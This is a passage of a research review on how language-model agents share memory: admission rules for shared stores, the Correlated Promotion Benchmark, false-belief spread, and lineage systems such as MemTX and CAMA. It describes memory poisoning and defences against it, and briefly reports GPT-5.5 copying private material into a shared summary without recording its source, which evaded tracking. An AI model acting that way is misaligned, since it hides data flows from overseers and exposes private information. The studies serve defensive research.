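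Their work also shows how design choices can hide or alter a result. They reproduced Wang's main finding for one type of network, where polarization rose by 0.590, compared with 0.584 in the original. On a random network it rose by 0.460 instead of 0.936, and rerunning the original code also produced different figures. In a separate study of agent activity, a recommendation algorithm seemed to have no effect until the researchers raised the limit from 12 to 20 actions per turn, because agents had been hitting the limit under every condition. When they gave agents richer personas, the posts took a wider range of positions but did not use a more varied vocabulary. Comparing the wording of posts would have missed this, so it is a poor way to judge whether agents hold similar beliefs.

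Another objection, raised by Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg in 2025 in *Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, is that the models may be repeating what they learned about human groups. If a model has read about the naming game, a population that settles on a convention may be reproducing a known result. This matters most to researchers who use agents to learn about people, and less to someone who runs a group of agents, because the agents agree either way.

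### Agents on live platforms

Platforms where agents meet outside an experiment offer larger populations but give researchers less control. Hashemi and colleagues cite observational studies that found both social influence and homophily, the tendency to connect with similar others, on Chirper.ai, a platform with about 32,000 language-model agents. Homophily makes neighbours agree even when no agent has changed its opinion, as happened in Ye's simulation, where stances were fixed.

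De Marzo and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of Moltbook, the site that Zhang and colleagues copied for their HEARTBEAT experiments. The studies, one by De Marzo and Garcia and the other by Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, found complex structures and statistical patterns typical of human social networks. These findings concern how the site is organised and do not show whether its members' opinions converged.

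To learn whether accounts on Moltbook influence one another's opinions, a researcher would have to poll the same accounts at different times and know which model and instructions each one uses. Two accounts that run on the same model might give the same answer before either has read the other's posts, so the researcher would also have to ask each model the same questions outside Moltbook.

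## What happens when agents read and write one shared store

Suppose the town's residents stop keeping private memories and write everything they learn in one notebook at the post office. Pia writes that the bakery is closing. She no longer has to meet anyone to spread the news, because everybody who checks the notebook before going shopping will read it. If she is wrong, her one entry misleads all of them.

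Restatements also become harder to recognise. If Lars reads Pia's line in the notebook and adds his own version, Ruth finds two entries by two residents. If Lars had told her the news in person, she could have asked him where he heard it.

Yu's simulated web had no admission step, but other shared stores have one. A bad decision at this step affects every later reader, whereas with private memories it would mislead only one agent.

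### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which tests this step. "Promotion" here means admission.

In the main part of the benchmark, a team of six agents works for six rounds. Each round, the program hands out any new documents, shows the agents the team's shared beliefs, and prompts them for claims worth adding. Agents write each claim as one sentence and list the documents and shared beliefs it is based on. An admission rule then admits the claim, requests more evidence, keeps the claim private or abstains. Only admitted claims enter the store, where every agent can read them from the next round on. The rule's input includes the claim, the cited documents and the current beliefs, but not whether the claim is true.

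In one scenario, an agent reads a web text in round 2 that names Petra Kyle as the new head of the Croften county board, while another agent reads one that names Maro Dain. In round 4, a third agent receives a register document confirming that Kyle is the head. The researchers invented all the scenarios, so they know which claims are true and which documents copy others. The program also logs every read and write. At the end, a separate model call, named the consumer, answers a question such as who heads the board. It must use only the shared beliefs and reply "unknown" if they don't contain the answer.

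Each of four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 5) went through 100 configurations:

- **60 base configurations.** A second agent may or may not corroborate a fact, two agents may receive conflicting facts, or a later document may make sense only with an earlier one. Ten of these repeat another configuration with the claims in a different order.
- **40 dual-source configurations.** One agent receives two documents in the same round that make the same claim. In ten the claim is true and the second document is independent. In the other 30 the claim is false and the second document copies the first, either word for word (ten), reworded and labelled as web text (ten), or reworded and labelled as a register document (ten).

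The researchers measured four things:

- **False admission** is the share of the false claims put to a rule that it let into the store. True admission is the same share for true claims.
- **Damage** is the number of times the consumer read the store while it held at least one false belief, as a percentage of the number when every claim gets in.
- **Adoption** is the share of configurations in which the consumer gave the false answer.
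- **Correctness** is the share in which it gave the true answer, among configurations that had one.

If the false claim about Maro Dain enters the store in round 2, the consumer's reads in rounds 3 to 6 all count as damage, for a total of 4 reads. Ten more copies of the claim would not change the total, because damage depends on when the first falsehood enters the store, not on how often agents repeat it.

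Claude Opus 5 also graded whether each claim asserted the false proposition, the true one or neither. A person graded 120 claims without seeing the model's grades, and the two agreed on 87% of them.

### What the consumer did with a false belief

When the store held one false belief and nothing to contradict it, the consumer gave the false answer in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The table combines results from all models and admission rules.

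| False beliefs in the store | True belief also there | Cases | Consumer gave only the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 553 | 98% |
| 1 | Yes | 160 | 15% |
| 2 | No | 22 | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 8 | 0% |
| 3 or more | No | 57 | 89% |
| 3 or more | Yes | 24 | 42% |

The 98% figure is weak evidence of gullibility, because the prompt described the beliefs as "vetted" and told the consumer to use nothing else, and no model could know who heads an invented board. A person with the same instructions would answer the same way. The figure does show that once an error passes the admission rule, nothing later catches it.

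Agents would probably adopt a false record less often when it contradicts a fact they know well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a single agent that writes its conclusions into the store it reads from. When the model saw only false records about 36 real facts, its chance of repeating the falsehood ranged from 71% for the facts it knew least to 41% for those it knew best.

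Having a true belief beside the false one helped a great deal, but some consumers gave both values. Counting those answers, the false value still appeared in 60% of Qwen's answers, 43% of Gemma's, 33% of Llama's and 16% of Claude's. These cases all come from the scenarios with conflicting facts, where a confirmation arrived later, so the benefit might be smaller elsewhere.

### How the admission rules failed

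The researchers compared the rules with a store that admits everything. The table gives the range over the four models, in percent.

| Rule | False admission | True admission | Damage | Adoption | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 32–47 | 65–77 |
| Majority vote | 11–100 | 10–96 | 86–100 | 34–45 | 62–77 |
| Model as judge | 33–100 | 32–100 | 47–100 | 19–45 | 40–78 |
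| Independence vote | 12–31 | 5–13 | 24–29 | 11–18 | 17 |
| Source-type gate | 12–16 | 13–48 | 11–15 | 6–9 | 58–65 |

In the running teams, the majority-vote rule admits a claim if it cites a supporting document and nothing in view contradicts it. Most false claims pass because the agent got them from a document that supports them. With Qwen, the rule admitted every false claim. With Llama, it refused 89% of them, but the damage was still 98% and adoption fell only from 47% to 45%. Llama's agents repeated false claims many times without citing anything, and the rule refused those repeats after it had already admitted a cited version.

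**Model as judge.** Qwen and Gemma admitted almost every claim to the store when they acted as judges. Llama and Claude Opus 5 cut damage by about half, but neither could tell true claims from false ones. Llama admitted 33% of false claims and 32% of true ones, and Claude admitted 47% and 44%. Correctness fell from 73% to 40% with Claude as judge but rose from 68% to 78% with Llama. Llama's agents submitted so many claims that some version of the truth probably got through anyway.

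The **independence vote** groups near-identical documents and requires support from two separate groups. It refused all the word-for-word copies, but it also refused 87% to 95% of the true claims. In the 60 base configurations, it admitted nothing with any model. In some of those scenarios, independent corroboration existed but went to a different agent. The rule counts only the documents that a claim cites, so each agent's claim probably arrived with a single source. A reworded copy counted as a second source and usually got a false claim admitted.

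The **source-type gate** admits a claim if it has fresh support from a document labelled as authoritative, such as a register, and nothing contradicts it. It was the only rule that kept adoption of false claims low while leaving the consumer able to answer most questions. With all four models, however, every false claim it admitted came from the ten configurations in which a reworded copy carried the register label, and in those the consumer adopted 70% of the falsehoods. The gate's 6% to 9% adoption rate therefore reflects the researchers' decision to mislabel documents in one configuration out of ten, and it would presumably rise in proportion if more documents were mislabelled.

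The gate also leaves out true claims that have no official source. It answered none of the questions in scenarios where a later document depended on an earlier fact. In an agent society, agents would hear most news from one another, so few claims would be labelled as official, and an agent summarising a conversation could attach the wrong label. Chen and colleagues found the same limit in their single-agent store, where marking records with their origin helped only if the marks matched whether the records were true.

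#### Sending doubtful claims to a person

Another rule in the benchmark, from *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026), refers every claim with correlated support to a reviewer. Only admitting a claim changes the store, so referred claims stay out, and the rule did about as badly as the independence vote. Qi, Xu and Li tested it on the assumption that people would do the reviewing.

Qi's team labelled 120 possible memories from its own project's agent logs. When a program stored every repeated claim, 44% of the stored memories were unsafe, and counting distinct sources only reduced this to 40%. When the program referred everything that wasn't independent to human reviewers, the unsafe share fell to 3.3% and the program still stored 88% of the good memories by itself, but people had to review 49% of the candidates. The team's own, more elaborate system was about as safe (3.2% unsafe)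 and needed more reviewing (69%).

These results did not carry over to logs from outside the project. The reviewers judged none of the 133 memories proposed from the logs of coding agents safe to store automatically, even though 11 had passed the system's checks. Many were standard test output or notes about one particular bug. Reviewing is also difficult for people. Two reviewers agreed on only 59% of the labels, though they never both approved the same memory.

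#### Fixed test cases

Li and colleagues also ran ten rules on 400 fixed cases assembled from public fact-checking data and Wikipedia citations. They defined the right action as admitting a supported claim only if it had two independent sources, so the scores measure agreement with that definition. As a judge, Claude Opus 5 wrongly admitted 8% of the claims it should have held back, compared with 23% to 29% for the other three models. But it kept more than half of all claims private and chose the right action only 41% of the time.

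Two simple classifiers trained on other cases of the same kind reached about 65%, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule, so the evidence contains useful patterns that the rules miss. However, the classifiers need all the evidence on a case at once, which a running team doesn't have.

### Independent support and truth

Detecting copies perfectly would not solve the problem, because independent sources can both be wrong. To test this, the researchers added 30 configurations for Qwen and Claude so that true and false claims each appeared with a word-for-word copy, a reworded copy and an independent second document. They also tried an independence vote that is told which documents are copies, a rule no real system could use. The table shows how often each rule admitted the claim, in percent, pooled over the models that ran each case.

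| Rule | Word-for-word copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent document: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90 / 90 | 90 / 95 | 95 / 97 |
| Model as judge | 55 / 50 | 57 / 55 | 80 / 93 |
| Independence vote | 0 / 0 | 72 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Source-type gate | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 100 |
| Independence vote that compares meaning | 0 / 0 | 10 / 15 | 95 / 95 |
| Independence vote that knows the copies | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 90 |

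The rules admitted false and true claims at similar rates in almost every cell. Admission depended much more on the form of the second document than on whether the claim was true. Even the rule that could identify every copy admitted 95% of the false claims that had independent support. It also rejected every true claim whose only second source was a copy, although repeating a claim doesn't make it less likely to be true.

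A vote that compares meaning instead of wording caught about 90% of the reworded copies. It might also count two honest sources as one when they happen to say the same thing, a problem Metales and colleagues had in their news test. Each single-model figure is based on ten configurations, so small differences mean little.

### Two published systems in the same test

Mem0 is one of the two memory products Kwon tested. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which a language model compares each new fact with similar stored facts. The model then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing.

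Li's team let Mem0 manage the store and admitted every claim. Mem0 merged between 5% (with Qwen) and 86% (with Llama) of the claims into existing records. But the share of configurations with a false belief in the store hardly changed (50% to 62%, compared with 50% to 63% without Mem0), and adoption stayed between 32% and 51%. When Lars repeats Pia's false entry, merging the two still leaves one false entry, which is enough to mislead a reader. When the researchers put Mem0 behind the source-type gate, it did no better than the gate alone.

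Mem0 replaced this design in April 2026. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, the new version only adds facts and never overwrites or deletes them. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both facts with their dates. It also stores what agents say with the same weight as what users say. Keeping every fact preserves history, but in a shared store it would let agents' restatements accumulate and leave the retrieval step to deal with them. The benchmark's results come from a setup in which Mem0 still merged duplicates.

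A-MemGuard is a defence against planted memories. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes it as reasoning separately from each retrieved memory and filtering out those that lead to a different conclusion from the rest. In the benchmark, its consistency check compared each new claim with the cited documents and the five most similar beliefs. It refused none of the false claims with Qwen or Claude, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. The false claims agreed with the documents they came from, so there was no inconsistency to find. With Claude, the check kept about half of all claims private, including a third of the true ones but none of the false ones.

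If most of a store is false, a gate that checks new claims for consistency with the store can reject true ones. Chen and colleagues found that a gate of this type pushed the false share of their store to 99.3% with every model they tested.

### How much falsehood did the loop produce?

The benchmark also tests the loop directly. For the 60 base configurations, Li and colleagues ran the Qwen and Claude teams twice, once as usual and once with the agents unable to read the shared store. Both runs admitted every claim and let the consumer read the store.

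| Team | Agents read the store | Claims per configuration | False beliefs stored | Damage (reads) | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 1.3 | 33 | 147 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 1.7 | 33 | 147 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 8.3 | 28 | 115 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 2.2 | 27 | 122 | 23% |

The loop produced at most one of Claude's 28 false beliefs and none of Qwen's 33. The rest came from the false documents the researchers handed out. Li and colleagues conclude that the loop added agreement to existing falsehoods but did little to increase exposure to them.

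The table suggests that it didn't add much false agreement either. The store accepted every claim, so the number of false beliefs stored equals the number of times an agent asserted the falsehood, and that number hardly changed. Claude's agents made about six more claims per configuration when they could read the store, and 189 of their claims cited a shared belief. But almost none of the extra claims asserted the planted falsehood, and many were probably hedges or comments. An earlier scoring method counted any claim that cited a false document as false, which gave 324 false claims in Claude's 100 configurations, whereas grading what the claims asserted gave 56.

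This result resembles Yu's, where stopping honest agents from publishing lowered acceptance by only 1.3 points. But the test would have missed several effects of a loop.

It counted only restatements of the planted falsehood. If one agent writes that the bakery might close and another gives a firm closing date, the second claim is a new error, which the grader would have marked as neither true nor false.

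Llama's agents repeated themselves most. In the same 60 configurations, they stored 307 false beliefs, about nine times as many as Qwen's, although both teams received the same documents. Most of the extra ones must therefore be repetitions. Some may come from agents raising their own documents again, and others from agents copying the store. Running Llama without access to the store would have separated the two, but the researchers tested that condition only on Qwen and Claude.

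A false claim needs no support to enter a store that admits everything. Repetition should matter more if the store counts a claim's supporters before admitting it, because a copy could then provide the support the claim needs. Li and colleagues note that they did not test this.

#### What a false copy does to readers

Over all 100 configurations, Llama's agents stored 735 false beliefs and Qwen's stored 62. Yet damage was almost the same (265 and 263 reads), and so was adoption (47% and 45%). By definition, copying a false belief doesn't change measured damage. It can change adoption, but one uncontested falsehood already misled the consumer 98% of the time, so a copy could hardly make things worse.

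Copies of a false belief could do more harm in a store that also holds the true one. When the store held one true belief, the consumer gave only the false answer in 15% of cases with one false belief and in 42% with three or more. The second figure rests on 24 cases, probably most of them Llama's, so it is weak evidence that copies outweigh the truth. Copies can also push the truth out of the prompt, as they did for Ruth. In an example from *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), a user asks for low-carb frozen vegetables, and restatements of an old recommendation for keto bars crowd out the correction.

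Reading the store may also stop agents from reporting what they know. Qwen's agents made 78 claims when they could read it and about 100 when they couldn't, but the number of false claims was the same. An agent that sees a fact already on record may not report its own confirmation. Similarly, in an information cascade, Pia's choice reveals nothing about her own hint. Missing confirmations could explain why adoption was slightly higher when agents read the store, but the difference was three configurations out of 60 for Qwen and two for Claude.

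A loop can matter much more when an agent has no other source. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues started a single agent with a store in which 90% of the records were false, and let it add its own conclusions for 150 steps without deleting anything. In most runs, the store ended up either much cleaner or almost entirely false, depending mainly on how readily the model copied what it retrieved. The direction was usually set within a few steps, so the timing of the verified records the researchers added mattered more than their number.

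These results hold for an agent that retrieves records at random. When the program ranked records by similarity instead, the share of runs that ended in falsehood changed by 50 percentage points. By contrast, agents in the benchmark worked for only six rounds and kept receiving outside documents.

The early rounds mattered in the benchmark too. The first false belief entered in round 1 or 2 in all but two of the runs that had any. Changing the order in which the rule considered claims altered the contents of Llama's store in all ten comparisons and Gemma's in six, but never Qwen's. The store allowed agents' claims to be contested or replaced, but no rule used this option or removed a belief later, so all 1,695 false beliefs that got in stayed there.

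### Habits that pass through memory

A shared store can pass on habits as well as claims. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether an agent picks up a preference from another agent's stored work. One agent wrote four answers to each of 20 open-ended questions, and an evaluator chose which one to store. The evaluator had a built-in bias toward long answers in some runs and toward phrases that suggest authority, such as "studies show", in others. A second agent then retrieved five stored answers before answering new questions. Liu compared its answers with those it gave after reading an unbiased store.

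The preference for length carried over with the model DeepSeek V4-Chat. On Liu's measure, where 0 means no difference, the gap was 13.18 when the store kept the answers intact. It fell to 2.03 when a language model merged similar answers into summaries, because summaries are shorter. Liu detected an effect even when only 20% of the stored answers were biased.

To find out how the preference spread, Liu first retrieved answers from the biased store at random, so that only their content could matter, and then used normal retrieval on answers that a model had rewritten to remove the bias. Content and retrieval had similar effects, with content slightly ahead. The paper's introduction calls content dominant, which overstates the difference.

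The preference for authority phrases did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The figure of 11.45 for it in the abstract comes from one exploratory run that Liu could not reproduce. This is only weak evidence that such habits can't spread. According to an appendix, the evaluator in some of the controlled runs scored answers about equally however many authority phrases they had, so there may have been little bias to pass on.

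The length result also has limits. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no effect, though Liu ran Claude only once. The stored answers differed by eight words on average (298 against 290), and the paper gives different sizes (13.18, 6.82 and 9.7) for what looks like the same comparison. The evaluator's clean scores run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 13 is hard to interpret. The study shows that, with one model, a habit can pass between agents through stored examples, but not how strong or common the effect is.

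### What follows for agents that pool experience

Agents can benefit from sharing what they learn. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that could use records of other users' tasks. The records helped most when an agent had no relevant experience of its own, and helped little when it did. Their quality also mattered most for agents without relevant experience, because those agents have nothing to check the records against.

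Records can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents learned to use a tool that later changed. They completed 3% to 10% of the final tasks with no earlier experience, and 97% to 100% with experience that was still valid. With out-of-date experience, they completed 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Every record was accurate when the agent wrote it, and none was copied from another. Ten of them looked like strong evidence, but all were wrong because the tool had changed. A pooled store collects such records faster than a single agent does, and the independence vote would admit them.

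Pooling can still correct errors if agents make different ones. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) learned by writing notes to themselves. One wrote that it had to build towers by throwing objects rather than placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. Other agents had recorded different errors or none, so the researchers suggest letting agents share their findings.

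This works only while the agents learn separately. If on the first day they had all read the note about throwing, they might all have stopped trying to place objects, and none of them would have found the error. A team could let each agent record its own findings before it reads anyone else's.

When a task's result can be checked, a system can also store how well each lesson worked. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, keeps a verifier's judgement with each record and uses it to decide which records to retrieve, merge and retire. It beat the strongest earlier method in all 16 combinations of model and test, and by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. Filtering records once at the start gave only part of the gain. A failed task can expose a bad lesson about a website, but no task result would reveal that the store has the wrong name for the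 head of the Croften county board.

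## Keeping track of where a claim came from

None of the admission rules in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark removed a false belief once it was in the store. Removing it would not be enough, because agents may already have restated it, summarised it or acted on it. To find those restatements, summaries and actions, a program needs a record of what came from the original claim.

### What to store with each claim

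Keeping lineage takes only a few extra fields. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, a study from October 2026, each record holds its text, the time and the following:

- **Source:** where the claim first came from, such as a person, a document or an agent's own observation.
- **Parent:** the earlier record that the model restated or drew on. A first-hand observation has none.
- **Family:** an identifier shared by all records that descend from one original claim.
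- **Validity:** whether the record is still current or a later one has replaced it.

When a program saves a paraphrase, whatever the wording, it copies the source and family of the record it retrieved and lists that record as the parent. Two very different summaries of one record therefore belong to the same family. If two residents visit the bakery separately, their records start two families, even if both describe it in the same words.

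The notebook at the post office might contain these records of the bakery rumour. They all go back to Ruth's glance at the shutters, so they form one family.

| No. | Time | Writer | Text | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday noon | Ruth | The bakery's shutters are down. | none |
| 2 | Tuesday noon | Ruth | Perhaps the bakery is closing down. | 1 |
| 3 | Tuesday evening | Omar | The bakery is probably closing down. | 2 |
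| 4 | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Omar | I have cancelled my weekly bread order. | 3 |
| 5 | Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Pia | The bakery is closing down. | 3 |
| 6 | Wednesday afternoon | Lars | The bakery is closing for good. | 5 |
| 7 | Wednesday evening | Ruth | The town is losing its shops. | 6 |

The rumour is record 2, and records 3 to 7 are its five descendants.

### Correcting the rumour

On Thursday the baker writes record 8: "I was at the dentist on Tuesday. The bakery is staying open." Ruth withdraws her guess.

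If the notebook doesn't record lineage, retracting Ruth's guess removes only one line. Omar, Pia and Lars's entries remain, with nothing linking them to her guess. If a shopper's program has room for four records about the bakery, it may retrieve those three along with the baker's statement, so the baker appears to be contradicting three residents.

With lineage, the program starts at record 2 and follows the parent links down to all five descendants. The next step depends on the kind of record. Records 3, 5 and 6 repeat the claim, so the program marks them as withdrawn. Record 7 is a broader conclusion that other evidence might still support, so the program sets it aside until a model can rewrite it from the remaining records. Record 4 reports an action, and marking it would not restore Omar's order, so the program has to tell him.

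Record 1 stays valid because the shutters were down. A program that withdrew the whole family, instead of only the descendants of the guess, would lose this true observation. The next shopper's program now retrieves the baker's statement and Ruth's observation, leaving room for two other records, such as the baker's complaint about his tooth. The withdrawn entries stay in the notebook as a record of why Omar cancelled his order.

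Deleting a harmful memory but not what the agent derived from it can leave most of the damage in place. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly turned its experience into new skills. Removing the harmful skills it had started with recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, though not all, of that performance, and required a complete list of the derived skills.

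A program can also restore an earlier copy of the whole store, which doesn't require knowing where each claim came from. But restoring Tuesday morning's notebook would also erase everything true that the residents had written since.

### What the Memory Echo study measured

The study defines Memory Echo as the extra exposure in retrieval that an old claim and claims derived from it gain without new independent evidence. The term is narrower than "echo effect" because it covers only which records the program retrieves, not whether they persuade the model. The old claim may have been true.

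The researchers ran 190 questions from four public test collections in each of four memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem). For every question, they planted a wrong answer taken from another question in the same collection. One store, for example, held "abstract art" as the place Caroline had moved from. They tested each question with three histories. In the first, the program stored the wrong answer once. In the second, it also retrieved the answer six times without saving anything. In the third, it saved a new record derived from the answer after each of the six retrievals.

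Next, the researchers added the right answer to every store as a verified correction and ran 30 more queries that saved nothing. Finally, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the question. The study's main measure of exposure, called echo density, is:

ED = Σᵣ wᵣ bᵣ sᵣ ÷ Σᵣ wᵣ, with wᵣ = 1 ÷ log₂(r + 1)

Here r is a record's rank in the results, bᵣ is 1 if the record belongs to the old claim's family and 0 otherwise, and sᵣ is its similarity in meaning to the original claim. If the original ranks first among four records and the others are unrelated, ED is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43) = 0.39.

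| Measure | Stored once, or only read | Written back six times |
|---|---|---|
| Echo density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Average echo density over the 30 later queries | 0.19–0.20 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Final answers that repeated the planted error | 0% | 20–23% |
| Final answers that were correct | 98% | 64–68% |

Reading alone had no effect, but write-back filled the results with copies, which remained after the correction. How often they appeared hardly changed over the 30 queries, although the program had stopped saving new copies. In three of the four systems, echo density was 0.660 at the first query and 0.654 at the last.

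The test saved a copy for every retrieval, so the growth in copies was part of the design. The copies also had weak competition, because the other records in the published examples are fillers marked as containing no answer. The result therefore shows what six copies can do to a correction, but not how quickly copies build up in normal use. Reading a record may also do more harm in a system like Smallville's, where each retrieval resets the record's recency.

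### The remedy and its parts

The study's remedy, called Family-Provenance-Authority (FPA), acts between retrieval and the answer and deletes nothing. It first picks one record from each family, using this score:

score = retrieval score + 0.35 × confidence + 0.80 × source reliability − 0.18 × ln(1 + writes + retrievals) − 4 (if a later record has replaced it)

A record with ten writes and retrievals in total loses 0.43 points. The rule is the reverse of Smallville's in this respect. FPA then excludes records that a verified correction has replaced. In the last stage, it tells the model to prefer verified evidence, checks the draft answer against that evidence, and sometimes substitutes a short verified phrase.

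FPA raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, while three other ways of choosing records reached between 85.5% and 86.1%. With Kimi K2.6, FPA raised accuracy from 78.2% to 91.6%. The starting figures average the read-only and write-back histories, so half the cases had little to repair. The researchers also tested FPA's parts with DeepSeek.

| Parts in use | Correct answers | Answers that repeated the old error |
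|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| One record per family | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Excluding replaced records | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Both of these | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Both, plus verified evidence | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| All of these, plus the answer check | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Grouping by family alone made answers worse because it also removed useful context. Excluding replaced records nearly eliminated the old error but did not raise accuracy. Accuracy rose with the verified evidence, which in this test was the correct answer itself. FPA reached 100% with A-MEM and Mem0, which is less surprising because it already had the answer.

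When the correction was missing or unreliable, FPA lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, because it withheld old records without replacing them. It also lowered accuracy on travel planning from 78.5% to 69.0%, because the model had not been repeating old answers there and filtering only removed useful history. On shopping and medical questions, where the model had been repeating old answers, accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points. Errors in the family identifiers made almost no difference, which fits the finding that family grouping contributed little.

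### From one agent to a group

The Memory Echo study concerns a single agent, and the benchmark supplied the family and validity labels. A program that runs one agent can fill in the parent field itself, because it put the records in the prompt. When Lars tells Ruth about the bakery, though, her program receives only a sentence. Unless his message includes the parent and family of the record it came from, her program will put the claim in a new family.

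The study was also designed so that every copy came from the planted claim, which meant that keeping one record per family never discarded a second witness's evidence. If Omar had spoken to the baker's assistant as well as to Ruth, his record would have two origins, and placing it in Ruth's family would hide the assistant's evidence. Family grouping has the same weakness as telling a model to count each source once.

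The correction would also have to reach more places. In the study it entered one store, whereas Ruth's neighbours may each have a private copy of the rumour. A notice to every agent could reach them all, but lineage would show which agents had received the claim and what they had done with it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, a withdrawal has to reach every derived copy in every agent that read the claim, and research on shared memory rarely tests whether it does.

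### Systems for shared memory

#### Storing the links: MemClaw

MemClaw is a live memory service for groups of agents. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) describe how it stores each record's writer, status and permitted readers, and a link to any earlier record that the new one replaces. They tested the service with ArgusFleet, a program they wrote for the purpose.

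To test lineage, ArgusFleet wrote 50 chains of four records. Each chain covered an invented incident, such as a rise in failed checkouts, and recorded the first observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a check on the fix. Starting from the last record, ArgusFleet traced all 50 chains back to the first, with the right writer at every step. But ArgusFleet had entered the parent links itself, so the test shows that the service keeps the links it receives but doesn't show whether agents would supply them.

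Another test wrote pairs of contradictory facts to the service. In all 90 cases where both facts were stored, the service marked the older one as outdated. But it rejected 206 of the 400 planned writes, because a filter for near-duplicates ran before the check for contradictions. "The bakery closes at five" and "The bakery closes at six" are almost the same sentence, so a filter like this can reject a correction as a copy of the error. Repetitive wording in the test itself also caused some of the rejections.

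The developers tested the service themselves and did not compare it with another system. They also did not test what happens to the records derived from a record when the service marks the original as outdated.

#### Withdrawing descendants: MemTX

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, built a layer between agents and their memory that borrows from database transactions. An agent first saves a claim as a draft. To commit it, meaning to make it available as a belief that others can rely on, MemTX checks four things:

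1. The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source is highly trusted.
2. The claim is valid at the current time.
3. It does not conflict with a better-supported or more recent belief.
4. None of its ancestors is awaiting withdrawal.

MemTX also blocks actions that cannot be undone, such as refunds, while another draft is pending. If an agent later withdraws a belief, MemTX finds everything derived from it and handles each item by type, much as in the bakery example. It withdraws derived beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and logs actions as reversible or irreversible.

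The researchers tested MemTX on 90 scripted cases, 60 with a trap and 30 in which the agent should simply act. They compared it with eight other methods, five based on earlier systems and three with one of MemTX's features added. With Qwen3-8B, MemTX completed 95.6% of the cases and the next best method 82.2%. With GPT-5.5, it completed 75.6%, slightly fewer than the best alternative (77.8%). In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX never paid out on a wrong value with any of the five models, while the other methods did so in 12.5% to 50% of episodes.

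All the tools were mock-ups, and the researchers wrote the cases around the failures that MemTX targets. They checked the withdrawal rules automatically across 5.5 million possible states of a small system and found no violations. The protocol specifies the final step of repair but doesn't carry it out, so it logs that someone should reverse an order without reversing it.

#### Reviewing support before storage: GovMem

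Qi and colleagues tested the GovMem review system on their own project logs. GovMem groups the observations behind a proposed memory by shared documents, prompts, tools or parent events, looks for evidence against the claim, and checks where the claim applies. It then stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

In an artificial test, 59.7% of the memories that a program stored because they had been repeated were unsafe. GovMem reduced this to 4.0% while still storing 96% of the good ones, and people had to review 15% of the candidates. On the project's real logs, GovMem stored only 45% of the good memories without review. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, stored 97% of them and sent fewer candidates to people, but 9.7% of what it stored was unsafe, about three times the share for GovMem. The team also wrote 35 tasks to test whether bad memories cause harm, but did not run them.

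#### Separating copies at retrieval: CAMA

Whether two records count as separate evidence depends on the question as well as on where the records came from. Suppose Omar and Pia each read a notice on a bakery's door saying it is closing. Their records are two separate pieces of evidence that there was a notice, but only one that the bakery is closing, because both got that from the notice. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CAMA (Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration), which groups the retrieved records separately for each question.

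A trained network gives every record a degree of membership in several evidence groups. Parent links push related records towards the same group, but the network can overrule them. A group's strength equals the strongest membership of any one record, so ten more copies don't increase it. CAMA then estimates the effective number of sources:

N = (Σⱼ pⱼ^α)^(1/(1 − α))

Here pⱼ is group j's share of the total strength, and α controls how much weight the stronger groups get. Two equally strong groups give N = 2. Two groups with strengths of 1 and 0.2 give N of about 1.4 when α is 2. CAMA scores each possible answer by group, giving more weight to groups with reliable sources.

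If N is too low or the answer too uncertain, CAMA can search again with a reworded question or follow a parent link to an earlier record. Following a link may lower N by showing that two apparent sources have the same parent. Without parent links, CAMA can reword its searches but cannot trace a claim back. Lin and colleagues report that CAMA outperformed earlier methods on several benchmarks and reduced false majorities.

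### What lineage cannot settle

Lineage is only as complete as the links that agents and programs record. In one group of MemTX tests, an agent copied private material into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX can block this if the agent names the private record as a parent. GPT-5.5 copied the material without naming the record, and all nine methods failed all of these cases with every model. Li and colleagues call this the most important open problem that their tests exposed. For the same reason, MemTX never repairs a descendant if nobody recorded its parent.

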